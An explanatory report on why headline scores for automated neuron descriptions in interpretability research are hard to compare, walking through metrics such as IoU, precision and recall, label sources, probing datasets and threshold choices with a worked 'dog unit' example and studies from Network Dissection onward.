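# Why headline scores for automated neuron descriptions are hard to compare

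## How a neuron description gets a score

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through layers of simple computing elements called neurons. Each neuron produces a number that is high for some inputs and low for others. Interpretability research tries to work out what each neuron responds to. The simplest way is to collect the inputs that produce a neuron's highest numbers, look for what they have in common, and describe it in a few words, such as "dogs" or "verbs about returning somewhere". Researchers used to do this by hand, which is impractical when even GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. Automated methods now write the descriptions, in some projects by the million. Many of these descriptions are wrong, so every project needs a way to grade them, and papers usually sum up the grades in one number.

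Those numbers can look more comparable than they are. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) counted 194 interpretable units among the 256 in the last convolutional layer of an image network, or 76%. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reported mean scores between 0.57 and 0.71 on a small language model, depending on the text used. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported 95% accuracy for neurons in a much larger language model.

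These figures measure different things. The 194 are units for which human raters, shown 15 images with the most activating patches highlighted, agreed that a human-written phrase fitted most of the patches. Raters accepted the automatic labels for only 71% of those units. The 0.57 to 0.71 is a mean correlation between a unit's real activations and those a language model predicted from the description, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The 95% is how often a judge model, given the description, correctly predicted whether the neuron fires in a passage, with random text as the contrast.

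Tests of that last sort often use a measure on which random guessing doesn't score 0. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), for instance, reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rate on 50 passages that activate the unit and the success rate on 50 random ones. A judge who flips a coin scores 0.5 on that measure, on average, but 0 on a correlation.

### Units, descriptions and concepts

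A *unit* is any single number computed inside the network, such as a neuron, a channel of an image network, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A unit is *active* on an input when its value is above the threshold researchers chose for that study. A *description*, which many authors call an explanation, is a short text about which inputs make the unit active. The *concept* is the property the description names, which each input either has or lacks. The *probing dataset* is the collection of inputs on which researchers compare the unit with the concept.

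Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe in one phrase. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to reproduce a layer's activations after passing them through a much larger hidden layer in which almost all values are zero. Researchers hope that each element of that larger layer, called a feature, stands for one thing. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with autoencoders of up to 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time. Tigges and colleagues argue that plain neurons are good enough to study, so the need for autoencoders is again in dispute. The choice makes little difference to scoring, because a feature, like a neuron, takes an input and returns a number.

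### Writing the description, then testing it

Before a description can be scored, some method has to produce it, and the choices made at that stage affect the score. Bau and colleagues drew their descriptions from a fixed list of labels. They ran a large set of labelled images through the network, marked the regions where each unit's activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared them with the regions that human annotators had labelled "lamp", "wheel", "grass" and so on. The best-matching label became the unit's description.

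Researchers usually use another language model to describe neurons in a language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, showed GPT-4 passages on which a GPT-2 neuron was active and asked it to summarize the pattern briefly. Paulo and colleagues do much the same for autoencoder features. They collect activations over 10 million tokens of web text (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then give the model that writes the description, the *explainer*, 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed.

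In the second stage a *scorer*, usually also a language model, predicts the unit's behaviour from the description. It may predict an activation for every token (*simulation*), pick out the passages that activate the unit (*detection*), or judge whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the unit (*fuzzing*). The more accurate the predictions, the higher the description's score. In the work of Paulo and colleagues, the description "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scores 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, about verbs and nouns related to online accounts, scores 0.71 on detection and 0.75 on fuzzing, so which test is harder depends on the description.

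The fixed-list method combines the stages by using the same score to select a label and to grade it. Grading a description on the examples used to write it is risky, including with language models, because the description can fit those examples and fail on others.

### A score compares two lists

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, noticed that nearly all of these procedures have the same structure, and they fitted 19 earlier studies into it. An evaluator records how strongly the unit activates on each input in the probing dataset, which gives the activation vector *a*. The evaluator also records whether each input shows the concept, as 1 or 0, or as a fraction if raters disagree, which gives the concept vector *c*. The score is a function *s*(*a*, *c*) of the two vectors. Simulation also fits this structure, with the scorer's predicted activations used as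 *c*.

The rest of this report illustrates scoring with a made-up example in which a unit is active on 500 of 10,000 images. The proposed description is "dogs". Dogs appear in 400 of the images, and the unit is active on 200 of those 400.

| | Dog | No dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Unit not active | 200 | 9,300 | 9,500 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Is "dogs" a good description? One can ask what share of the active images contain a dog. This is *recall*, and here it is 200/500 = 0.40. One can also ask on what share of the dog images the unit is active. This is *precision*, 200/400 = 0.50. Or one can penalise both kinds of miss at once and divide the images that have both a dog and activity by the images that have either. That is *intersection over union*, or IoU:

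IoU = 200 / (500 + 400 − 200) = 200/700 = 0.286

With both lists reduced to ones and zeros, the general formulas are short. Write *n*(*a*) for the number of active inputs, *n*(*c*) for the number that show the concept, and *n*(*ac*) for the number where both hold:

- recall = *n*(*ac*) / *n*(*a*)
- precision = *n*(*ac*) / *n*(*c*)
- IoU = *n*(*ac*) / (*n*(*a*) + *n*(*c*) − *n*(*ac*))

Precision and recall depend on what is treated as the truth. If the description is treated as a prediction of the unit's activity, recall is the share of that activity the description catches, which is 0.40 here, and precision is 0.50. Some researchers instead treat the unit as a detector of dogs, which swaps the two values for the same unit. A reader who compares "precision" across two papers may therefore be comparing different cells of the table.

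The three measures also require different amounts of labelling. To measure recall, someone only has to check which of the 500 active images contain dogs. Precision and IoU require finding every dog in the collection, including the 200 that didn't activate the unit, which means labelling all 10,000 images. Oikarinen and colleagues give this as a main reason why studies with paid human raters have mostly measured recall or something close to it. However, recall alone fails one of the two sanity checks they propose for metrics, and precision alone fails the other.

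### Four choices behind every score

Oikarinen and colleagues sort the differences between scores into four components: the metric, the source of the concept labels, the granularity, and the probing dataset. The table describes five published procedures by these components. One of its metrics is the F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used to re-examine the descriptions that Bills and colleagues had published.

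| Procedure | Metric | Source of labels | Granularity | Probing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, automatic labels | IoU | Human annotations | Pixel | Labelled images assembled for probing |
| Bau and colleagues, human check | Close to recall | Paid raters | Whole image | Labelled images assembled for probing |
| Bills and colleagues | Correlation, on a mix of top and random text | Language model | Token | The network's training data |
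| *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* | F1-score | Generated text and a language model | Whole input | Generated text and training data |
| Paulo and colleagues, detection | Accuracy, on 100 activating and 100 other passages | Language model | Passage | Sample of web text |

No two rows match, and the two procedures of Bau and colleagues come from a single paper.

Papers that use the same detection test can score it with different metrics. *Semantic Regexes* uses balanced accuracy, whereas van der Ben and colleagues use AUC, the chance that the scorer rates a randomly chosen activating passage above a randomly chosen non-activating one. Their mean detection scores range from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text, but a balanced accuracy of 0.67 would not indicate equal performance.

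The source of the labels can change a score even when the metric stays the same. Suppose that, instead of annotating the 10,000 images, a researcher generates new pictures from the prompt "dog" and counts only those as dogs. Any ordinary image that contains a dog is then mislabeled as having none. Human raters and language models each make different kinds of labeling mistakes.

A unit's IoU depends on whether it is computed over images or over pixels. Suppose the dog unit responds to dogs' heads. It agrees with "dog" on every image where a head is in view, but it misses most of the animal's pixels, so its IoU is lower when computed over pixels. An IoU of 0.286 over images therefore doesn't indicate the same degree of match as an IoU of 0.286 over pixels.

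Oikarinen and colleagues ask that the probing dataset share no inputs with the data used to write the description. This prevents a description from being scored on the examples used to write it, but it doesn't determine which inputs to collect.

### What a unit responds to and what it does

Everything above concerns how a unit responds to input. Oikarinen and colleagues define the goal of an input-based description as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. A unit also affects the network's output, and a description of that effect would approximate a different function, from the unit's activation to the output. Their scheme leaves out these output-based descriptions, and they concede that this omission may be its most significant limitation.

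A description that fits a neuron's inputs well is easy to mistake for an account of what the neuron does. In its announcement of the work by Bills and colleagues, OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or increment a count of sentences. The description "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

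The same thing happens in real units. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that adds the name "John" to the output for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. Its detection score is 0.6. A low score would be a poor reason to dismiss this feature as meaningless.

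Researchers test an output-based description by intervening on the unit, which means changing its activation and observing what the network does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses one mode of evaluation to test whether a neuron activates on all and only the inputs that refer to a concept, and another to test whether it plays a causal part in how the network handles that concept. Paulo and colleagues also built an intervention score. Across the features they tested, it had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing, so features that were harder to describe by their inputs were, on average, a little easier to describe by their effects. Even a high input-based score is weak evidence about what would happen if someone switched the unit off.

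### From single scores to a headline

Each score applies to one unit and one description. Papers report on hundreds or thousands of these pairs, and their headline scores take three forms that behave quite differently.

One kind of headline score is the mean of the scores for individual descriptions, such as the correlations of van der Ben and colleagues. A mean of 0.6 could come from mostly middling descriptions or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones.

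Another score is the number or share of units that pass a cutoff. The dog unit, at 0.286, would count as a detector under the IoU cutoff of 0.04 that Bau and colleagues used, but not under a cutoff of 0.3. OpenAI reported descriptions that scored at least 0.8 for over 1,000 GPT-2 neurons, about 0.3% of the 307,200 total. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, puts that project's yield at about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure, roughly five times as many. For a recent model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that around 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) have one main job. Cammarata warns in a footnote that this share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one views as "one thing". The jump from 1.7% to 90% may well reflect better models and tools, as Cammarata argues, but the two percentages measure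 different things.

It also matters whether the count is of concepts or of units. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an image network, and found that they matched 93 concepts: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The number of units that matched a concept can be larger, since several units may match the same one.

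The remaining form is a ranking, either of methods for writing descriptions or of the networks they describe. A ranking stays the same if a test lowers every score by the same amount. Bau and colleagues found that different IoU thresholds changed the number of detectors in every network while the relative order stayed stable. Other choices do change the order. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from examples across a feature's whole range of activation beat those written only from its strongest examples, but added that this advantage would disappear if the test used only the strongest examples. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer treatment of the method of Bau and colleagues, ResNet comes first among five image networks by the number of distinct concepts its units detect, but VGG comes first when that number is divided by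 the number of units in the layer.

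## Which inputs are counted

The dog example assumed that someone had checked all 10,000 images for dogs. Few large image collections are labeled that completely, so anyone who computes a score has to decide what to do with the unchecked images. Bau and colleagues give their rule for Network Dissection in one easily missed sentence below their formula, and that rule can raise an IoU by half.

### How Network Dissection counts pixels

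The probing dataset, Broden (for "broadly and densely labeled"), has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. Bau and colleagues assembled it from five existing collections of scenes, objects, object parts, materials and textures. They merged synonyms and dropped any label with fewer than 10 images. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept, but a scene or texture label applies to the whole image. A program also gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

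The procedure for one unit is as follows:

1. Run every image through the trained network and record the unit's activation map, a coarse grid of values showing how strongly the unit responds at each position. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 the grid is 14 × 14 for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, so each value stands for a patch of 256 pixels.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the annotation, filling in the pixels between grid points with weighted averages of their neighbours.
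3. Mark as active every pixel above the unit's threshold, which only 0.5% of its values exceed.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both active and labelled, and the pixels that are either. Add up both counts over the images.
5. Divide the first total by the second to get the IoU. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label, and the unit counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

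Because overlaps and unions are summed across images before the division, images with many active or labelled pixels have more influence on the IoU. Suppose one image has an overlap of 90 pixels and a union of 100, and another has an overlap of 0 and a union of 10. The IoU is 90/110 = 0.82, whereas the average of the two images' own IoUs is 0.45.

### Leaving out images without the right kind of label

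The five collections had different purposes, so the labels are very uneven. Bau and colleagues give these figures:

| Category | Labels | Average images per label |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

(The labels add up to 1,376 and not 1,197, probably because some words belong to more than one category.)

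Nearly every image in Broden has colour labels, but at most 47 × 140 = 6,580 images, about a tenth of the collection, have texture labels. A unit that responds to stripes is active on striped shirts and sofas in ordinary photographs of rooms, where nobody labelled textures, and a plain IoU would count all of that activity as error. If the unit's active pixels were spread evenly across Broden, about 90% of them would be on images with no texture label, so its IoU for "striped" could not exceed about 0.10, even if it detected stripes perfectly.

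Bau and colleagues compute the IoU for a concept only on images that have at least one label from the concept's category. Zhou, Bau and Torralba repeat the rule in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a short workshop paper on the same method, and note that some images have no texture labels.

The rule changes the dog example a lot. Suppose only 250 of the 500 active images have any animal label, the 200 with dogs and 50 with other animals. In Broden, dogs fall under objects, a much broader category, but the arithmetic works the same way. All 400 dog images are still counted, because "dog" is an animal label.

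| | All images | Images with an animal label |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 500 | 250 |
| Dog | 400 | 400 |
| Both | 200 | 200 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 200/700 = 0.286 | 200/450 = 0.444 |

Recall doubles and IoU rises by more than half, although the unit is the same. With any other numbers, precision would still stay the same and recall and IoU could not fall, because the rule removes only images that lack the concept's label.

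The restricted IoU is 0.444 whatever the 250 excluded active images show. If they all contain unlabelled dogs, the unit matches "dogs" better than either column suggests. Over all images, recall would be 450/500 = 0.90 and IoU 450/700 = 0.643 (somewhat less if there are also unlabelled dogs in images where the unit was inactive). If they are all photographs of cars, the unit responds to cars more often than to dogs, and "dogs" is a poor description.

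The rule also affects which label a unit gets. A unit's best texture label and best colour label are compared on IoU, but the texture IoU comes from a tenth of the images and the colour IoU from nearly all of them. This should favour sparsely labelled categories. The human ratings in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* offer weak evidence of this. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units but only 39% for texture units, although they accepted 96% of the human-written descriptions of texture units. The evidence is weak because the list of 47 textures may lack the right word.

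Still, there is a good case for the rule. Researchers can only test a concept in images where someone has looked for it, and counting an unlabelled dog as "no dog" would be an error. Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks, and they used the same images and rule for all of them. However, the rule assumes that annotators who labelled one object in an image looked for all the others. This is doubtful for Broden, which combines object labels from two collections with different lists of objects.

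A paper that uses the rule should therefore report the IoU over all images beside the restricted IoU, the number of images that remain, and the share of the unit's activity they contain. For the dog unit, that share is 50%, so half of the unit's activity went untested. Looking through a random 50 of the 250 excluded images would take a few minutes and could show whether they contain dogs or cars. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, propose several coverage measures to report beside IoU. One is pixel-level recall, the share of active pixels that the label covers. They argue for reporting the measures together because each has weaknesses on its own.

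### One name for different counts

The code that Bau and colleagues released does apply the rule, ignoring unlabelled images. It also contains a disabled line with the formula over all images, and a note on a third option, which would ignore unlabelled pixels too. According to the note, this option "does not work that well".

Later papers give the formula without the rule. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, the 2020 update of the method, computes IoU over every position in a held-out set of scene photographs. It needs the rule less because a segmentation model labels all the images for all 1,825 concepts. But the model makes mistakes. Its mean IoU is 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials, so a unit that tracked an object perfectly could still get a low score. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) compares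 descriptions based on human labels with those based on model labels, and attributes the differences to misalignment and to how fine-grained the labels are.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection from single concepts to logical formulas such as "water or river, but not blue". Their IoU formula sums over all inputs, with no restriction by category, yet they describe the single-concept version as equivalent to Network Dissection. The difference may be small in practice because they used only the ADE part of Broden. The same photographs there have scene, object and part labels, so a restriction by category would probably exclude fewer images. The notes to their code also describe the vision part as an extension of an existing Network Dissection program, so the software may apply a rule that the printed formula omits. La Rosa and colleagues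 restate both methods with a sum over the whole dataset.

| Source | Images | Concepts | Who labels | Images in the printed IoU formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | Broden | 1,197 | People, and a program for colours | Those with a label of the same category |
| *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* | Held-out scene photographs | 1,825 | Segmentation model | All |
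| Mu and Andreas | ADE part of Broden | 1,105 | People, and a program for colours | All |

One unit seems to have been scored under both the first and the second procedure. The 2020 paper gives unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 an IoU of 0.090 for "airplane". The project page of Bau and colleagues shows an airplane unit, number 151, with an IoU of 0.150 in the same layer of a VGG network also trained on the Places365 scene photographs. The 2017 code counts units from 1, so if the 2020 paper counts from 0, they are very likely the same unit. The images, labels, activation threshold and category rule all differ between the two procedures, so these numbers don't show how much of the drop comes from the rule. But a reader comparing the two scores would naturally conclude that the unit with 0.150 was the better airplane detector.

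### Testing a description on the data that produced it

Network Dissection uses the same IoU to choose a label and to grade it, and the highest of many measurements tends to be too high. If ten labels each have a true IoU of 0.03 for some unit (the value a very large collection of similar images would give), and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest of the ten will be about 0.045 on average. That is above the 0.04 cutoff, although all ten true values are below it. Broden has 1,197 labels, and the problem is likely to be worst for scenes, where the average label has only 38 images.

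The bias grows with the number of candidates. Mu and Andreas found a mean IoU of 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Part of this increase is surely real. For one unit, the single-concept label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, while a longer formula described sports fields in general and reached 0.17. When they inspected 128 units by hand, they judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. However, they used the same images to find the formulas and to score them, and a longer formula has more chances to fit chance patterns in those images. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially.

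The remedy is to choose the label on one half of the images and score it on the other half. "Held-out" in a paper doesn't always mean this. The images in the 2020 paper were held out from the network's training, but the method chose each unit's label on the same images it used to compute the IoU.

That paper does properly test the airplane unit on fresh data. It used the unit's peak activation to separate two classes of airplane from all other classes in ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each focus on one object, and balanced accuracy was 85.6%. This can't be compared with the IoU of 9.0%, since guessing would score 50% and the test doesn't require locating the airplane's outline. But the result does support the label, because neither the images nor the ImageNet classes were used to choose it.

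### When the probing data differ from the training data

Testing a neuron description on examples that weren't used to write it doesn't help if both sets of examples come from the same narrow source. La Rosa and colleagues ask how one would know whether a neuron recognises planes in general or only planes in the sky. If every plane in the probing dataset is in the sky, no split of that dataset can distinguish the two.

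Researchers could probe a network with data like its training data, which shows what a unit usually responds to, or with different data, which tests whether the description holds more widely. Network Dissection does some of both, since it shows Broden's mixture of rooms, materials and textures to networks trained on scenes or objects. Whether a unit counts as "active" then depends on the probing data. If the threshold is the top 0.5% of the unit's values on that data, even a unit that barely responds to anything in the collection will have active pixels and will get a best-matching label from them.

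Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading a single collection of text can be. They studied the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. This layer summarises each sentence in 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. Then they looked at the ten sentences from each source that activated a neuron most.

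On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. On the novels, its top sentences included one in which a character takes a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each dataset suggests a clear description of the neuron, but a different one.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. They knew the source of each set but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, against 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four sources. There was also a pattern in 82% of the sets of sentences that scored highest along a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture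 of the neurons).

The study is small. Bolukbasi and colleagues report 25 neurons, but their counts for the four sources also add up to 25, so they may have studied 25 sets of sentences from fewer neurons. They checked earlier layers only informally and looked only at the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives two main reasons why a neuron's top sentences can suggest different patterns in different text sources. First, the four sources occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, so a simple linear classifier can tell which source a sentence came from. The top sentences from two sources may not activate the neuron to a similar degree. The ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in only 38% of the pairs of sources compared. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences at the edge of any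 one source are likely to resemble each other, however the neuron responds to other text. The paper also lists annotator error as a third possible cause.

A description based only on the Quora questions could well have passed a test on new Quora questions and still been wrong about the novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend running such experiments on several datasets, and van der Ben and colleagues have since measured how much scores change between collections of text.

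## Where the thresholds are set

Choosing the inputs doesn't settle which of them count as active. Activations can take any value, raters may disagree about whether a picture shows a dog, and a description can fit a unit slightly or very well. Researchers turn each of these into a yes or no, and papers often call any of the resulting cut-offs "the threshold":

- The *activation cut-off* determines when a unit counts as active on an input.
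- The *concept cut-off* determines when an input counts as showing the concept.
- The *detector cut-off* determines when a match is good enough to call the unit interpretable.

Network Dissection counts a unit as active on the top 0.5% of its values and as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. It needs no explicit concept cut-off, because the annotations already give a yes or no for every pixel. When several people rate each image, researchers have to choose a cut-off. Oikarinen and colleagues count a concept as present if at least half of the raters see it. Suppose three raters look at the 500 active images in the dog example. All three see a dog in 150 images, only two in another 50, and only one in another 60. Recall is 200/500 = 0.40 by majority, but 0.30 if the raters must be unanimous and 0.52 if one rater is enough.

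### How low is an IoU of 0.04?

If a unit's active region and the concept's region are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means they share just under 8% of their area. A philosophical critique, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), calls the 0.04 cut-off "surprisingly low" and objects that it is unexplained. It also objects that even the best examples match "only to 30%". That is a little harsh, since two equal regions with an IoU of 0.30 share 46% of their area.

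Bau and colleagues could have made a better case for 0.04. A unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels can't cover much of a concept that fills a large part of the images. Broden's eleven colours, for instance, each cover about 9.1% of the pixels on average. Even if all of a unit's active pixels had one such colour, its IoU would be only 0.5/9.1 = 0.055. A unit unrelated to the concept would have an expected IoU below 0.005, however large the concept, so 0.04 is at least eight times the chance level for any one label. An IoU above 0.04 is decent evidence that the unit is related to the concept, but not that the concept describes the unit well.

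This defence depends on the activation cut-off. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) applied Network Dissection with the top 5% of values instead of the top 0.5%. At that setting, an unrelated unit would reach an IoU of 0.04 by chance on any concept that covers more than a sixth of the pixels.

The kind of annotation also matters. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) kept the 0.04 threshold for chest X-rays, where some labels were boxes drawn around signs of disease. A box usually includes some healthy tissue, so even a unit that matched the diseased area exactly would have an IoU below 1. The paper defends this choice on the grounds that only the comparison between models matters.

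### Counts change more than rankings

That defence goes back to Bau and colleagues, who found that the order of the networks was stable across detector cut-offs. They published counts only for a cut-off of 0.04, but later figures allow a rough check. La Rosa and colleagues report a mean IoU for single-concept labels of 0.05 in ResNet-18 (standard deviation 0.03) and 0.03 in AlexNet (standard deviation 0.02). Many units must therefore have an IoU close to 0.04.

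If the scores were normally distributed (they are probably somewhat skewed), about 63% of ResNet-18's units and 31% of AlexNet's would pass a threshold of 0.04. At 0.06, about 37% and 7% would pass. ResNet-18 stays ahead, as Bau and colleagues would expect, but its lead grows from twofold to more than fivefold, so a claim that it is "twice as interpretable" as AlexNet would hold at 0.04 but not at 0.06.

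Rankings can change too, if one network has many modest matches and another has fewer but stronger ones. Bau and colleagues print the IoU of the two best units for "house", "dog", "train", "plant" and "airplane" in each of three networks. Here is how many of those ten units pass at different cut-offs:

| IoU above | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
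| 0.15 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

GoogLeNet ranks first at a cut-off of 0.10, but ResNet ranks first at 0.15. This result comes from thirty hand-picked units, so it doesn't refute a statement about whole layers, but it shows that the order needs to be checked at several cut-offs.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a slide presentation by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, counts only units with an IoU above 0.04 as detectors, but three units that fall just short appear later under the title "Interpretable Units in Self-supervised Networks". A "creek" unit scores 0.031 in a network that learned to predict sound from video frames, where a unit for running water would make sense. A "tree" unit scores 0.039 and a "head" unit 0.038 in a network that learned to colour grey photographs. The creek unit may be better than its score suggests. "Creek" is a scene label and covers the whole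 photograph, so if water filled a tenth of each picture, a unit that responded only to the water could not score above 0.10.

Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, object to the fixed line for a different reason. If every unit in a network barely passed 0.04, 100% of its units would count as detectors, which they say gives "a false sense of security". They instead average the share of units that pass across all cut-offs from 0.5 to 1. A unit that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 raises this average but would not change the share above a fixed line of 0.04.

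Their cut-offs start at 0.5 because they use a different measure of match, the average of two IoUs, one between the unit's activity and the concept's presence and the other between its inactivity and the concept's absence. For the dog unit, the two IoUs are 0.286 and 9,300/9,800 = 0.949, which average 0.617. That looks much better than 0.286, but a unit that was never active would score 0.48.

### Strict and loose activation cut-offs

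The dog unit was active on 500 images because the example set the activation cut-off there. Suppose a researcher ranks all 10,000 images by activation and finds 90 of the 400 dogs in the top 100, 200 in the top 500 and 260 in the top 1,000.

| Images counted as active | Dogs among them | Recall | Precision | IoU | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.220 | 0.25 |
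| Top 500 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.286 | 0.80 |
| Top 1,000 | 260 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.228 | 0.40 |

Recall is highest at the strictest cut-off and IoU at the middle one. Precision never falls as the cut-off loosens, because every dog image that counted as active still does. Someone could make "dogs" look like a good description by reporting recall on the top 100 images, or a worse one by reporting it on the top 1,000.

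The last column shows why a low IoU can be misleading. With only 100 active images and 400 dog images, no unit could score above 100/400 = 0.25, so 0.220 is close to the maximum. The 0.228 in the bottom row is slightly higher but much further from the maximum for that row.

A fixed percentage also works badly for units with unusual activations. Losch and colleagues built layers whose units output only 0 or 1. If such a unit outputs 1 on more than 0.5% of positions, the rule can set the cut-off at 1, which no output exceeds. With Network Dissection's default settings, only 4 of the 25 units in one layer got a label. This rose to 20 when Losch and colleagues searched for the best activation cut-off for each unit and concept. They also changed the measure of match, so the activation cut-off may not explain the whole difference. Searching for the best cut-off also makes it more likely that a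 label will fit the images by chance.

The label itself can change with the activation cut-off. La Rosa and colleagues loosened the cut-off for 100 units in steps, from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%. Colour labels became more common and object labels less common. The researchers found that colours and objects cover similar areas on average, which counts against the explanation that larger active regions favour larger concepts. They attribute the shift to units responding to different concepts at different levels of activation.

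### Below the strongest activations

In the dog example, 90% of the top 100 images show dogs. The share is 27.5% for images ranked 101 to 500, 12% for those ranked 501 to 1,000, and under 2% for the rest. "Dogs" describes the strongest activations well and the middle ones poorly. La Rosa and colleagues designed their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, to describe each part of the range separately:

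1. Collect all of a unit's non-zero activations on the annotated photographs and split them into five bands with K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values.
2. For each band, treat as active only the pixels whose activation lies within it.
3. Search for the logical formula of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with those pixels.

In the last layer of ResNet-18, they found that many labels in the lower bands meant very little, and they call such bands "unspecialized".

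| Band | Mean IoU | Share of units with an unspecialized label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

Labels in the lowest band were typically lists of colours, such as "black or blue or grey", and the same few labels appeared for many different units. La Rosa and colleagues then ran the method on untrained networks and got labels of this kind in every band. The search seems to return them when the activations carry no information about the concepts.

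Yet this band has by far the highest IoU, probably because it is so large. If a band covers a third of all pixels and an unrelated label covers half, their IoU is 0.25 by chance. La Rosa and colleagues report a mean IoU of 0.15 over all five bands, against 0.08 for formulas fitted only to the top 0.5%, and they note that the two lowest bands raise the five-band average.

Above the lowest bands, the labels tend to become more specific as activation rises, from broad categories like buildings and sky to particular objects. One unit responds to streets in increasingly specific settings, while another is labelled with windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. Mu and Andreas put the figure at 31% when they looked only at the strongest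 activations. Both judgements are subjective, and it is harder for five labels to be related than for one label to be coherent. Still, a unit that seems to respond to a coherent concept in its top 0.5% of activations may well respond to unrelated concepts at lower ones.

Weaker activations affect the network's predictions, but the strongest have far more effect for their number. When La Rosa and colleagues masked the lowest of five activation bands, 9.7% of the network's predictions changed. Masking any one of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%, and masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%.

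The five bands also set thresholds, and a different number of bands could have been used. With more bands, the scores were slightly lower, and fewer than about 30% of the labels were new.

### Counting any overlap as a detection

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, criticise using IoU to grade logical formulas, because longer formulas almost always score higher. They propose a separate test, *detection accuracy*, which is the share of images containing the concept in which the unit's active region overlaps the concept at all. In the terms used here, it is a form of precision with a very lenient threshold for a match, since one shared pixel is enough.

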